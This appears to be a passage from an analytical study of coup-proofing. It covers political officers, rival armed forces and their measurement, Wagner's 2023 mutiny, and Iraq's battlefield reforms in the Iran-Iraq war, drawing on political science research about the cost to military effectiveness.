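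Russia has moved back towards political supervision but not, so far, to dual command, because its political officers cannot overrule commanders as their Soviet predecessors could. It dismantled the Soviet system after 1991, and Vladimir Putin began to rebuild a corps of political officers in 2018. In May 2026 Viktor Goremykin, the deputy defence minister in charge of them, said that their total number had "more than tripled", mainly through new posts in individual units. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army’s Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* notes that he gave no figures.

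According to Goremykin, the political officers maintain motivation and discipline, teach soldiers about their duties and help them stay in touch with their families. Eurasia Daily Monitor describes the expansion as a sign that Putin worries about the army's loyalty, and says it could anger commanders and weaken units. Both motives are plausible, and a long war with heavy casualties would give any government reason to worry about morale. The growing number of political officers alone doesn't show that Putin fears a coup. There is also no good evidence yet that the new officers have made Russian units fight better or worse.

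Goremykin also said that political officers frequently take command in critical situations. This gives the unit a replacement leader if the commander is dead or wounded. But if political officers take over because officials in Moscow dislike the commander's decisions, part of the old commissar's power has returned in practice, and commanders will have to consider their political officers' opinions before giving an order.

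## Rival armed forces that check one another

Counterbalancing means keeping separate armed forces, each with its own command, so that no single commander controls all the troops who could seize the capital. The second force may be a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a party militia. It might stop a battalion from marching on the palace, whereas a political officer can warn the ruler but can't stop the battalion alone.

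Counterbalancing weakens a state's fighting power, but how much seems to depend less on the number of forces than on how the ruler uses them. Two forces can fight well if they plan together, but even a strong guard adds nothing at the front if the ruler always keeps it in the capital.

### How a second force obstructs a coup

Coup plotters who face a second armed force must either defeat it or win it over. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, gives two reasons why winning it over is hard.

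Separate forces make it harder for coup plotters to coordinate, because their commanders rarely meet and an army plotter has no innocent reason to visit the head of the guard. Plotters also struggle to make credible commitments to the guard. They may promise to leave it alone once they are in power, but it could later help the fallen ruler return, so a new government has good reason to disband it. Guard officers can foresee this and may decide to fight.

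De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, four of them successful, and found that commitment problems, including the threat of resistance, mattered much more than coordination. Her sample may understate the importance of coordination, because it includes only attempted coups and would leave out plots that were abandoned because nobody dared to approach the guard.

### What the regular army loses

*Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) describes how African rulers weakened their regular armies while building up the forces that protected them. Siaka Stevens held power in Sierra Leone for seventeen years with the help of an Internal Security Unit that had Cuban advisers and modern weapons, and he eventually disarmed the regular army. Most rulers don't disarm the army, but even a small guard can take a large share of the equipment. If a guard has 20 percent of a state's soldiers and twice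 as much equipment per soldier as the army, it has a third of all the equipment.

Separate forces also struggle to fight together. They may use different radios, maps and procedures, and may share no commander below the ruler. Powell gives the example of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose air force accidentally bombed friendly ground troops during rebel invasions of Shaba province in the 1970s.

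The third cost arises when a ruler won't risk his best troops in battle. According to Powell, Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, refused to send his well-trained presidential division and other favoured forces to fight in Shaba or in the war of 1996–97, which ended his rule.

Iraq's prime minister Nuri al-Maliki faced a similar choice in 2014. Powell (2017) recounts in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* that Maliki had expanded a special operations force to 10,000 men under his direct control. That June, as many as 30,000 regular soldiers fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. In August, amid rumours of a coup, Maliki deployed commandos and elite units throughout Baghdad. The state clearly had better soldiers than those who fled, but the collapse in the north had more than one cause, because Maliki had also replaced experienced officers with loyalists.

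### Iran's army and Revolutionary Guards

In Iran's war with Iraq in the 1980s, two rival Iranian forces fought sometimes badly and sometimes well. The clerics who took power in February 1979 inherited an army that the Shah had built with American help. They purged thousands of officers and, that May, founded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a separate force of committed supporters. They had reason to fear the army, since in July 1980 the authorities uncovered a plot by officers to launch a coup from an air base in western Iran. Iraq invaded two months later.

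The two forces needed each other. The army had tanks, artillery, aircraft and officers who knew how to use them. The Guards and volunteers from the Basij militia had many highly motivated infantry with little training. Tanks are easy to ambush when no infantry protects them, and infantry suffers heavy losses attacking prepared defences without artillery support.

At first Iran's army and Revolutionary Guards cooperated poorly, partly because politicians had taken sides. Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, the president and commander-in-chief, favoured the army, while his clerical rivals favoured the Guards. In January 1981 an Iranian armoured division attacked near Susangerd with little infantry support. Its tanks got stuck in mud, and the Iraqis destroyed or captured many of them.

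Parliament removed Bani-Sadr in June 1981, and the two forces remained separate but began to plan operations together. Guards and Basij infantry broke into Iraqi positions, often at night, while the army provided artillery and armour. They ended the siege of Abadan that September and retook the city of Khorramshahr in May 1982.

Better coordination was only one reason for these victories. The Iranians were also defending their own country, and Iraq's army had serious weaknesses. Still, the same two forces did much better in the spring of 1982 than they had sixteen months earlier, even though Iran had no sudden supply of better weapons.

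The partnership deteriorated after Iran invaded Iraq in July 1982. Army officers objected to the high-casualty mass infantry attacks that Guards commanders favoured, and the two forces competed for scarce heavy weapons. The regime gave the Guards their own ministry in 1982 and ordered them to form air and naval branches in 1985, though it could barely equip the services it already had.

It is hard to say how much this rivalry contributed to Iran's failure to win, because Iran also struggled to get spare parts for its American weapons, while Iraq could buy arms from many countries. The Guards could also fight well. In February 1986, they led a difficult river crossing and captured the Faw peninsula.

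The army never overthrew the regime. The Guards probably helped to deter it, but the purges and the clerics attached to army units may have helped too. A war of national defence also gave officers a more urgent task than plotting a coup, as McMahon and Slantchev's model would predict.

### Counting forces by their size

A simple count of armed forces would treat a palace guard of 500 men as equal to an army of 100,000. Researchers therefore often use the "effective number" of forces, which gives more weight to larger ones. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, explain how it works. It includes every military or paramilitary organization capable of ground combat and counts regular soldiers and active reserves. If *s* is each organization's share of the total personnel, then:

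effective number = 1 / (sum of all *s*²)

Political scientists first used this formula to count parties in a parliament. For an army with 80 percent of the troops and a guard with 20 percent, the squared shares are 0.64 and 0.04, which add up to 0.68. Dividing 1 by 0.68 gives about 1.47.

| Shares of troops | Sum of squares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 80%, 20% | 0.68 | 1.47 |
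| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.375 | 2.67 |

Splitting the small guard in two barely changes the score, but making it as large as the army changes the score a lot. In 2012 Mali had an army of 7,300 and paramilitary forces of 4,800, according to Powell's 2014 article. If the paramilitaries count as one force, Mali's score is about 1.92.

The score leaves out much of what determines whether a second force can stop a coup. An army of 80,000 and a guard of 20,000 get the same score as an army of 20,000 and a guard of 80,000. The score also doesn't show where the troops are, how well armed they are, or whether their commanders hate each other. Iran's score would have risen towards 2 as the Guards grew closer to the army in size, but it couldn't have shown that the two forces cooperated better in 1982 than in 1981.

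A high score doesn't always mean that a ruler fears a coup, either. Böhmelt and colleagues acknowledge that a state may divide its forces for other reasons. A country might have a large gendarmerie because it needs armed police in the countryside, or because a colonial government left one behind. Such a force could still obstruct a coup, even if the ruler doesn't keep it for that purpose.

### Fewer coups, or only fewer successful ones?

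Scholars disagree about whether counterbalancing deters coup attempts. De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) finds that it makes attempts less likely to succeed but no less common, and that creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) finds that counterbalancing does deter attempts. Powell writes in a 2014 article that the 2012 study also found, as De Bruin later did, that counterbalancing lowers an attempt's chance of success.

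Powell's study covers the world from 1961 to 2000, and De Bruin's *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021) presents data for 1960 to 2010. De Bruin explains in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* that she used more than 2,200 sources to record how security forces in 110 countries were supervised, staffed, equipped and deployed. She could therefore identify the forces able to act as counterweights, which she couldn't have done from headcounts alone.

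Researchers measure counterbalancing in different ways, which may explain part of their disagreement. One study in Sudduth's review suggests that the relative size of the forces may matter more than their number. A reviewer of De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo wanted to see how old and new measures compare. The reviewer's own research had also left them unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

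Another possible reason is that rulers who expect a coup are more likely to create a second force. Counterbalancing would then appear alongside coup attempts even if it discouraged some of them. The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin can't rule this out as an explanation for the rise in attempts after a new force appears. This bias could hide a real deterrent effect in her data. Powell found fewer attempts despite the bias, which makes his result somewhat more convincing, unless the rulers who managed to divide their forces were already more secure.

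The age of the second force probably also matters. Officers who see the ruler building a rival force may fear for their budget and status, which gives them a reason to attempt a coup before it is ready. Once the force is established, they have lost that opportunity. An average across new and established forces therefore mixes two different effects.

Suppose a ruler faces a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power is 5 percent. An established rival guard would leave the number of attempts unchanged but cut their success rate to 30 percent, lowering his risk to 3 percent. In the year he creates the guard, though, the chance of an attempt doubles and the guard isn't yet ready to fight, so his risk rises to 10 percent. The guard therefore adds 5 percentage points of risk in the first year and removes 2 in each later year,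 so he needs two and a half more years to break even. A ruler who expects trouble this year may sensibly decide not to create one.

A second force can also make a coup bloodier. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but are more likely to do so where a second force counterbalances the army. She contrasts a bloodless coup attempt in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

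### When a ruler can create a second force

Whether a new force provokes the army seems to depend on the kind of force. De Bruin finds more coup attempts in the year after a ruler creates a popular militia or an intelligence service, but no statistically significant change after a new presidential guard or militarized police force. The difference may come from how much each force threatens the army's role, although dividing the data by type leaves fewer cases of each.

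Her case studies fit this pattern only partly. Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and survived. Modibo Keita of Mali created a popular militia and fell in 1968. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana also fell, but he had created a presidential guard, which appears from the statistics to be one of the safer choices. His attempt to install political commissars had also given his officers a grievance.

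Dictators can also reduce the risk through timing. Kyzym (2025) argues in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* that dictators add rival forces after a coup has failed. He compares how counterbalancing changed in countries with and without a failed coup, and finds a moderate increase after a failed coup. This fits Koga's account of when dictators purge their officers, since potential plotters are weak after a failed coup.

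But a failed coup also shows a ruler that he needs more protection. Kyzym's result would look much the same if rulers were adding forces in reaction to the scare rather than taking advantage of the army's weakness. The timing therefore doesn't prove that rulers can add forces safely.

Rulers also seem to learn from one another. Böhmelt and colleagues studied 145 states from 1976 to 2005 and found that states with a history of coups tended to follow other states with a similar history in counterbalancing. Merely having another undemocratic government as a model had no such effect. A ruler might therefore create a second force because of a coup in another country, before his own officers have alarmed him.

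### Accepting rebellions to avoid coups

Powell argues that rulers who fear coups knowingly accept a higher risk of rebellion. Coups have removed over five times as many leaders as rebellions have, so it can make sense for a ruler to protect the capital and let the countryside become more dangerous.

In his 2014 study of 49 African states between 1970 and 2000, Powell estimated the chance that a new civil conflict would begin in a given year. He counted conflicts between a government and an armed opponent that caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

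| Effective number of forces | Yearly chance of a new conflict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 5.9% |

If the annual risk stayed the same for ten years, a country with one effective force would have about a 10 percent chance of a new conflict, compared with 46 percent for a country with four. But four is unusual, since the median in Powell's later worldwide study of dictatorships was 1.6. The estimated annual risk is only 0.7 percentage points higher with two forces than with one.

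In a later study of 107 authoritarian states from 1971 to 2011, Powell found that divided forces were associated with more civil conflict only where coup risk was high. In a country with three effective forces, the yearly chance of a new conflict was 1.5 percent when coup risk was low, 2.7 percent when the chance of a coup attempt was 10 percent, and 5.8 percent when it was 20 percent.

This suggests that dividing the armed forces does less harm in itself than the ruler's reluctance to send his guards away. A ruler who fears a coup keeps his elite force at home instead of using it against rebels. The study doesn't observe where the guards were, so this explanation is an inference. Countries at high risk of a coup may also be unstable in ways that encourage rebellion. Powell controlled for wealth, population and several other differences, and excluded bloody coups that the conflict data had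 recorded as civil wars.

The same difficulty arises in foreign wars. Powell cites a statistical study by Pilster and Böhmelt that links heavier coup-proofing to worse battlefield losses. His 2012 dissertation, *Coups and Conflict*, finds that coup-proofing discourages leaders from starting international disputes. Coup-proofing may therefore also lead a ruler who knows his army is weak to avoid wars and threats, an effect that casualty figures would not capture.

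Mali shows how the bargain can fail. Its presidential guard, the Red Berets, helped the country go two decades without a coup. Before the coup of March 2012, soldiers complained that President Touré was not giving them enough resources to fight the rebels. Touré denied this. If the soldiers were right, neglect of the army helped cause the coup, which the Red Berets later tried and failed to reverse.

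### Wagner's mutiny

A second force protects the ruler only while its commander gains more from loyalty than from rebellion. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company led by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, had state funding, heavy weapons and thousands of fighters, many of them recruited from prisons. The Russian government used it in Ukraine and other countries, and it lost many fighters leading the capture of Bakhmut in May 2023. Wagner existed mainly to fight these wars, unlike the guard forces in Sierra Leone and Iran, but its commander was outside the regular army and openly feuded with the defence ministry.

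In June 2023 the ministry ordered volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and an armed column drove towards Moscow. Wagner shot down several Russian military aircraft, killing their crews. The column was within a few hundred kilometres of the capital when Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus and ordered it to turn back. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

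De Bruin's argument about commitment helps explain the mutiny. Members of a separate force resist a coup because they expect the new government to disband them. When the existing government threatens to do the same, they have a similar reason to turn against it. Merging a second force into the army may therefore be as dangerous for a ruler as creating one.

Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not Vladimir Putin, so it is debatable whether the mutiny was an attempted coup. It was still a serious threat to the regime, and much of the army that might have stopped Wagner's column was in Ukraine. The National Guard, which Putin had created in 2016 under a former bodyguard, didn't fight a major battle with Wagner. Afterwards the government moved to give the Guard heavier weapons.

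The effective number would probably not have reflected this danger. Powell notes that the index covers paramilitary organizations that are formally part of the state, and Wagner officially was not.

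## How Iraq fought better after Saddam loosened controls

By 1980 Saddam Hussein was using nearly every measure described so far, including political commissars and a party militia alongside the army. In 1986, with the war against Iran going badly, he relaxed many of these controls for the Republican Guard and a few regular divisions. Two years later those units won five offensives in under three months, and Iran accepted a ceasefire.

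The ruler, the country and the enemy stayed the same, so Iraq's culture and type of government can't explain the improvement. But other things changed between 1986 and 1988, above all the condition of Iran's army.

### The army that invaded Iran

Saddam had good reason to fear his officers. Iraq's army staged its first coup in 1936 and six more by 1941, and officers helped overthrow governments again in 1958, 1963 and 1968. One of Saddam's generals remembered him comparing the army to "a pet tiger".

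Talmadge draws on recordings and documents captured from Saddam's regime. In one conversation from 1980, a division commander told Saddam that a capable officer had missed promotion to brigade commander only because he wasn't in the ruling Ba'th party. Saddam allowed the promotion only after a long discussion of whether he could trust the man. Other officers rose from lieutenant colonel to major general, and then to command of a division, without holding the usual posts in between.

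Iraq's forces were poorly trained. The party's militia, the Popular Army, had 250,000 members in 1980, more than the regular ground forces. Its members got about two months of instruction and hardly learned to use heavy weapons. Few regular officers went to the Soviet Union to learn to use the weapons Iraq had bought there, because Saddam feared they would come home as communists.

The government in Baghdad made most of the decisions. Bharadvaj and Woods report in *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them* (2022) that Saddam even specified the size of individual trenches. Commanders who reported a defeat risked execution, so they often hid their losses, even though this meant getting no reinforcements.

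Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. Its forces outnumbered the Iranians by up to six to one in places, and the revolution and purges had left most Iranian combat units at 30 to 50 percent of their proper strength. But according to an Iraqi general whom Bharadvaj and Woods quote, nine divisions advanced along nine roads with no main line of attack. Some members of the air force thought they were preparing for an exercise until hours before the first strikes, so they had loaded the wrong munitions and the wrong amount of fuel.

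Iraqi tank crews couldn't fire on the move and often missed even when they stopped. Infantry didn't send out patrols, and artillery crews set their fuses wrongly. In Khorramshahr, a city of 70,000, the army couldn't send in tanks without infantry, but its infantry had never practised fighting in a city, so it had to rush a special forces brigade and a Republican Guard brigade through an improvised course. The army took about four weeks to capture the city and suffered some 8,000 casualties, and the invasion got little further.

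Iraq's engineers were an exception. They moved an armoured division across the Karun river at night, and Iraqi units were generally well supplied. Talmadge suggests that Saddam had less to fear from soldiers who could build bridges than from soldiers who could manoeuvre tanks. If poverty or culture had caused Iraq's failures, the engineers should have done badly too.

### Faw and Mehran

In 1982, as Iran drove Iraqi forces out and then invaded Iraq, Saddam reportedly had as many as 300 senior officers executed for poor performance. He also began promoting officers who had fought well and moving some of them into the Republican Guard. These changes were limited. In a 1984 recording, he considered bringing generals out of retirement to lead companies, normally a captain's job, because his junior officers were so weak.

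In February 1986 Iran crossed the Shatt al-Arab waterway at night, in a rainstorm, and captured the Faw peninsula, which gave Iraq its access to the Gulf. The Popular Army troops holding most of the peninsula soon fled. Iraq's leaders kept expecting the main attack elsewhere, possibly because commanders at Faw were afraid to report their losses. Iraq then counterattacked for weeks, eventually with the Republican Guard, but its infantry and tanks couldn't work together. Iraq suffered 8,000 to 10,000 casualties and failed to retake the peninsula.

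In May Saddam sent four divisions to seize the Iranian town of Mehran, which he hoped to exchange for Faw. The general in charge wanted to take the surrounding heights. Saddam refused, apparently because this would have required elite troops he wanted near Baghdad. Iran then occupied the heights and attacked from them. The general asked for air support, but the request had to pass through Baghdad because of restrictions on contact between the army and the air force. By the time Baghdad approved it, his troops had retreated. Saddam recalled him and probably had him executed.

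The battle of Mehran is unusually direct evidence that coup-proofing can weaken an army in battle. Saddam kept his best troops away because he feared for Baghdad, and his fear of cooperation between officers delayed the aircraft.

Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes Saddam's later reforms to a change in how he saw the threats he faced. The chairman of Iran's parliament had publicly called removing Saddam's regime a strategic goal in 1981. For several years Saddam could believe that his existing army was strong enough to prevent this, but that became much harder after the defeats at Faw and Mehran.

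His generals also put pressure on him. According to a Hungarian diplomatic report from Baghdad in April 1986, the army refused to take the blame for Faw and some commanders were demanding a free hand. Saddam may have worried that another defeat would turn them against him, in which case fear of a coup was itself a reason to loosen the controls. But the recordings suggest that the generals relied more on persuasion than threats. In March 1987 one commander was still pleading for three or four months to train his troops, and carefully asking Saddam's permission to explain why.

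### What Saddam changed, and for whom

The table summarizes the changes that Talmadge found.

| Area | Practice early in the war | Practice in the Republican Guard after 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Party membership, loyalty and family ties came first | Battlefield initiative counted for more; Saddam removed incompetent friends and relatives |
| Training | Little realistic practice, especially in large units | Exercises from squad to corps level, on full-size copies of Iranian defences |
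| Command | Baghdad controlled even tactical decisions and moved officers often | Field commanders had more control, and frequent rotation ended |
| Information | Officers hid bad news; the army and air force had little direct contact | Officers proposed their own strategy, and the services could communicate more freely |

Saddam also withdrew many of the political commissars. *Lessons Learned*, a study for the US Army War College (Pelletiere and Johnson, 1991), reports that those who remained could no longer countermand military orders. Stalin had made a similar change in 1942.

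The Guard grew from two brigades early in the war to 25 to 28 by the end, depending on the source. Reference books often did not show this growth because they listed a single Guard division throughout. Saddam withdrew Guard units from the front to retrain and re-equip them, and transferred outstanding officers to them from the rest of the army. Some firing ranges operated 24 hours a day. The workload made many officers reluctant to serve in the Guard, so Saddam improved their pay and benefits.

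Five regular divisions also received extra training: the 3rd, 6th and 10th Armoured and the 1st and 5th Mechanized. New naval infantry brigades practised crossing water and fighting in marshes, sometimes alongside the Guard.

Saddam kept other controls. Most of the Guard's top commanders were still Sunnis from his home region of Tikrit, and the Guard remained separate from the regular army. He also created the Special Republican Guard, mainly from members of the original Guard, to protect him in Baghdad. At Mehran he had held back elite troops to protect the capital. Having another force for that job probably made it easier to send the expanded Guard to the front.

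The first results were modest. In January 1987 Iran attacked towards Basra, Iraq's second city, and some regular Iraqi units fell apart. Guard units held their ground, but Iraq still couldn't counterattack effectively. In one attempt the infantry went southwest, the tanks went southeast, and the artillery gave neither much support. The Guard learned to hold together before it learned to coordinate an attack, probably because coordination takes much more practice. Saddam agreed to a further expansion of the Guard that March.

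### Five offensives in 1988

Iraq's offensives began with Faw. In the preceding weeks it moved troops around to suggest an attack further north, then struck on 17 April, the first day of Ramadan. The assault combined several movements:

1. At five in the morning, aircraft and artillery hit the Iranian positions with conventional and chemical weapons.
2. A naval infantry brigade landed on the southern coast, beyond the end of the Iranian line.
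3. At least two divisions' worth of Republican Guard troops attacked the southern end of the line, while others advanced from the coast into the town of Faw.
4. The regular army's 7th Corps attacked from the north. Its 6th Armoured Division broke through, and its 1st Mechanized Division met the Guard units coming from the south.

Iraq had also tried landings behind the Iranians at Faw in March 1986, but they failed. This time its artillery shifted fire when front-line commanders asked for it, and the air force flew more than 300 missions in support. Iraq retook the peninsula in about 35 hours.

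The Republican Guard led all five offensives:

| Start | Place | Balance of forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Faw | About 100,000 Iraqis against 5,000 to 15,000 Iranians | Iraq lost about 1,000 soldiers; Iranian losses were heavy |
| 25 May | Fish Lake, near Basra | Over 100,000 Iraqis, at least three times the Iranian force | The Iranians retreated within hours and left over 100 tanks |
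| Mid-June | Mehran | Several Iraqi divisions against two Iranian ones | Iraq encircled the defenders; casualties seem to have been low on both sides |
| 25 June | Majnoon Islands | Perhaps 2,000 Iraqi tanks against 50 or 60 | Iran suffered thousands of casualties, and many soldiers surrendered |
| 12 July | Dehloran, in Iran | Iranian numbers unknown | Iraq advanced 40 km, took about 2,500 prisoners and withdrew |

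The range for the Faw garrison is wide because Talmadge gives 5,000 to 8,000 defenders in the text and 8,000 to 15,000 in the summary table. Iraqi losses in the four later offensives were usually small, but there are no reliable totals.

### Better Iraqis or weaker Iranians?

When Iraq retook the Faw peninsula, its troops outnumbered the defenders by somewhere between 7 and 20 to one. Iran had a local advantage of about 20 to one when it captured the peninsula in 1986. Both times, a much larger force surprised a weak garrison, so winning alone is weak evidence of skill.

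Iran was also exhausted. It may have lost 50,000 men in its offensives between December 1986 and April 1987, and it then struggled to find volunteers. By spring 1988 it had about 600,000 troops, while Iraq had a million. The garrison at Faw, once about 30,000 strong, now consisted mostly of older soldiers and volunteers behind unfinished defences. After the battle at Fish Lake, observers found Iranian positions full of unused ammunition, grenades and gas masks. Many soldiers had evidently not wanted to fight. Iran's divided command also weakened its defence, and a clash with the US Navy on 18 April may have delayed its response at Faw.

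Exhaustion explains why the Iranians ran, but not how the Iraqis landed troops, moved several divisions on schedule and directed artillery at the right targets. All of this is easier, though, against an enemy that barely resists.

Fish Lake is a somewhat harder test because the Iranians initially counterattacked and caused significant casualties. Iraqi aircraft helped the ground troops by bombing the Iranians and spotting targets for the artillery. At Mehran in 1986, air support had come too late. The contrast is good evidence that the new command arrangements made a difference.

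Kenneth Pollack, a specialist on Arab armies whom Talmadge cites, is less impressed than she is. He thinks better planning by the general staff explains most of the improvement, and that Iraqi troops followed a rehearsed script without absorbing the ideas behind it. The Iraqis clearly got better at coordinating a planned attack, but there is much less evidence of the improvisation that Talmadge's top rating also requires. Pelletiere and Johnson give them more credit, calling the Iraqi army a "first class fighting institution". But they were writing for an American military that was about to fight Iraq and had good reason not to underestimate it. Even they thought Iraq had shown it could sustain a deep attack for only about a week.

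The effect of chemical weapons is harder to separate from that of the reforms. Iraq had used them since 1983, and in 1986 it used large amounts at Faw, which stopped the Iranian advance but didn't recover the peninsula. Rain and strong winds dispersed much of the gas that year, so the comparison with 1988 isn't fair, though it does suggest that gas alone couldn't win the battle. By 1988 the army had also learned to use gas more effectively. Pelletiere and Johnson say it preferred to target artillery, supply units and headquarters, and combined gas with its other weapons. Better training may therefore have made the gas more effective, and the gas may have made the army look more skilled than it was.

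Foreign help may also explain why Iraq fought better. Iraq imported about $42 billion in weapons during the war, and Iran about $11 billion. Iraq's oil income fell after Iranian strikes destroyed its oil terminals, so it paid for modernization with loans, according to the Modern War Institute's *Not Just Desert Storm and the Yom Kippur War*. Bharadvaj and Woods argue that outside support did more than greater professionalism to help Iraq survive Iran's invasion. They are probably right about survival, since Iraq could hardly have fought for eight years without that support. But Iraq had better weapons than Iran for most of the war and still couldn't coordinate an attack before 1988.

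The Guard got new equipment along with its new training, so comparing its performance before and after 1986 can't separate their effects. The United States also gave Iraq some tactical intelligence, and Pollack says the 1988 offensives benefited from excellent information about Iranian positions. Good intelligence would have helped the Iraqis plan their encirclements, but their commanders still had to carry them out.

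The Iraqis might also have improved because they had been fighting for so long. IDA, an American defence research institute, notes that the war's length and casualties forced both sides to adapt. But Iran had fought for just as long and performed worse at the end. Experience probably helped Iraq more once officers could discuss their mistakes and practise different methods.

Comparing units within Iraq's army is less informative than comparing units within South Vietnam's. The Guard held near Basra in 1987 where some regular units collapsed, which fits the different treatment they had received. But Saddam had also moved the best officers into the Guard, so part of the gap may have come from the regular units losing them. Regular units didn't lead any of the 1988 offensives, so there is no way to know how they would have fought with the same numbers, gas and intelligence.

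The reforms very likely made the Guard better at planned attacks, but Iran's collapse probably explains much of why Iraq won so quickly and with so few losses. Saddam also changed promotion, training, command and information management at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell which reform mattered most.

### Did the war itself make loosening safer?

A ruler who loosens controls needs some confidence that his officers won't use their new freedom against him. A long war may give him that confidence. In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) statistically estimated how the risk of a coup changes over time. They found that coups become less likely during long wars between states, and found no evidence that war makes them more likely. They argue that a long war closes off many of the ways officers and politicians plan and carry out a coup.

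Some of this pattern may have another cause, since a ruler who feels safe at home may be more willing to start a war or keep fighting one.

By 1986 Iraq had been at war for six years, so the risk of a coup may well have been lower than in 1980. McMahon and Slantchev's model gives another reason to expect this, because any general who overthrew Saddam would have had to face the Iranian invasion. But in 1984, four years into the war, Saddam still kept most of his controls. The lower risk may have made reform possible, but the defeats of 1986 explain its timing better. Saddam also seems to have still feared a coup, since he created a new guard for Baghdad while freeing the old one to fight.

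After the war, Saddam removed many of the officers who had led the Guard in 1986–88. One general later said that "heroes who survived the war" lost their posts because Saddam accused them of something or other. This supports Talmadge's view that he tolerated able commanders only while he needed them, although McMahon and Slantchev read the careers of Iraqi commanders differently. It also fits the finding about long wars, because officers had more opportunity to plot once the fighting stopped, and successful ones also had prestige.

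Talmadge argues that Saddam's changed view of the threats also explains why Iraq fought badly again in 1991 and 2003. Bharadvaj and Woods likewise see the problems of 1980 returning in both wars. The Iraqi army was still uneven in 1991, when some units surrendered as soon as they met coalition forces and others fought. In 2003 it collapsed much faster than many people had expected.

The restored controls may have weakened Iraq's resistance in these two wars, but we can't tell by how much because the enemy was so much stronger. In 1991 the coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before its main ground attack, and even the Guard of 1988 would probably have lost badly.

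Saddam could still have considered the controls a success after 1991, because he remained in power. In 2003 the invaders came to remove him. The controls still guarded against a coup, but the army could not stop the invasion, so it could no longer protect his rule.

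## How large the loss is across many wars

Researchers have compared casualties, victories and defeats across many wars to estimate how much coup-proofing weakens a typical army, which can't be judged from the cases of Iraq and Vietnam. One of them has also tested the ruler's choice in a laboratory.

Coup-proofed armies do worse in most of the results. How much of the gap is caused by coup-proofing is much less certain, because the states that practise it also tend to be poorer, face different enemies and enter different wars.

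### Casualties in battle

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing weakens soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes it harder to coordinate units. They compared attackers and defenders who fought each other in that period. According to Sudduth, they found that the more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more of its own soldiers died for each enemy soldier killed.

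The measure of coup-proofing is the effective number of ground forces, which reflects how a state divides its troops but not how it promotes officers or whether it lets them train. A regime that divides its army probably uses some of these other methods of coup-proofing too. The extra deaths may come from several methods together, so the result doesn't show that dividing the army is what causes them.

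The comparison is also relative, so the effects of coup-proofing cancel out when both armies are heavily coup-proofed. Iran and Iraq, for example, both divided their forces in 1980. If each lost one soldier for every enemy it killed, the ratio would fit the theory but would not show how badly both fought.

Pilster and Böhmelt took all their casualty figures from one reference work, Clodfelter's statistical history of warfare, so any mistakes in it carry over into their results. The alternatives have problems too. A US Army database that scholars often use contains 381 battles from only 18 of the twentieth century's 46 interstate wars. The United States, Israel or Germany fought in 85 percent of those battles, and the whole Vietnam War appears as a single battle with incomplete figures. Standard data on whole wars cover more countries, but they record only how many soldiers each country lost,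 not who killed them. Israel's total losses in the 1967 war, for example, don't show how well Egypt, Jordan and Syria each fought against it.

Ranking armies by casualties, even with accurate figures, can give a very different order from ranking them by the results of their wars. The table shows each country's casualties divided by its enemy's, so a lower figure is better.

| Country and war | Own casualties per enemy casualty | Result |
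|---|---|---|
| United States, Gulf War, 1991 | Under 0.03 | Won |
| Soviet Union, Winter War, 1939–40 | Over 5 | Won |
| India, second Kashmir war | 0.86 | Lost |
| Libya, war with Chad over the Aouzou Strip | 7 | Lost |

Measuring effectiveness by casualty ratios instead of victory can change a study's conclusion. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies are more likely to win their wars. When other researchers reran the analysis with casualty ratios, the democratic advantage disappeared, partly because they had to drop wars without usable casualty figures. Among the remaining wars, democracies that another state had attacked were still more likely to win, but their casualty ratios were no better than those of other states. Material strength and troop quality still predicted better ratios, so the casualty data do contain real information. However, a link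 between coup-proofing and casualties doesn't guarantee a link with defeat, which researchers have to test separately.

### Defeat in war

In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge (2018) studied victory and defeat in war. Earlier statistical studies often measured relations between a government and its army by whether the country had recently had a coup. But a country may have no coups either because its officers accept civilian rule or because the ruler has made plotting too dangerous. Neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup when they fought in 1991, so they scored the same on this measure.

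Counting only coups can hide much of the effect of an army's relations with its government. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all coup-free armies are contented and lose 30 percent of their wars, while the other half are suppressed and lose 70 percent. The gap between the two groups is 40 points, but together they lose 50 percent. If armies with a recent coup lose 60 percent, a researcher who only counts coups will find a gap of 10 points and conclude that relations with the government hardly matter.

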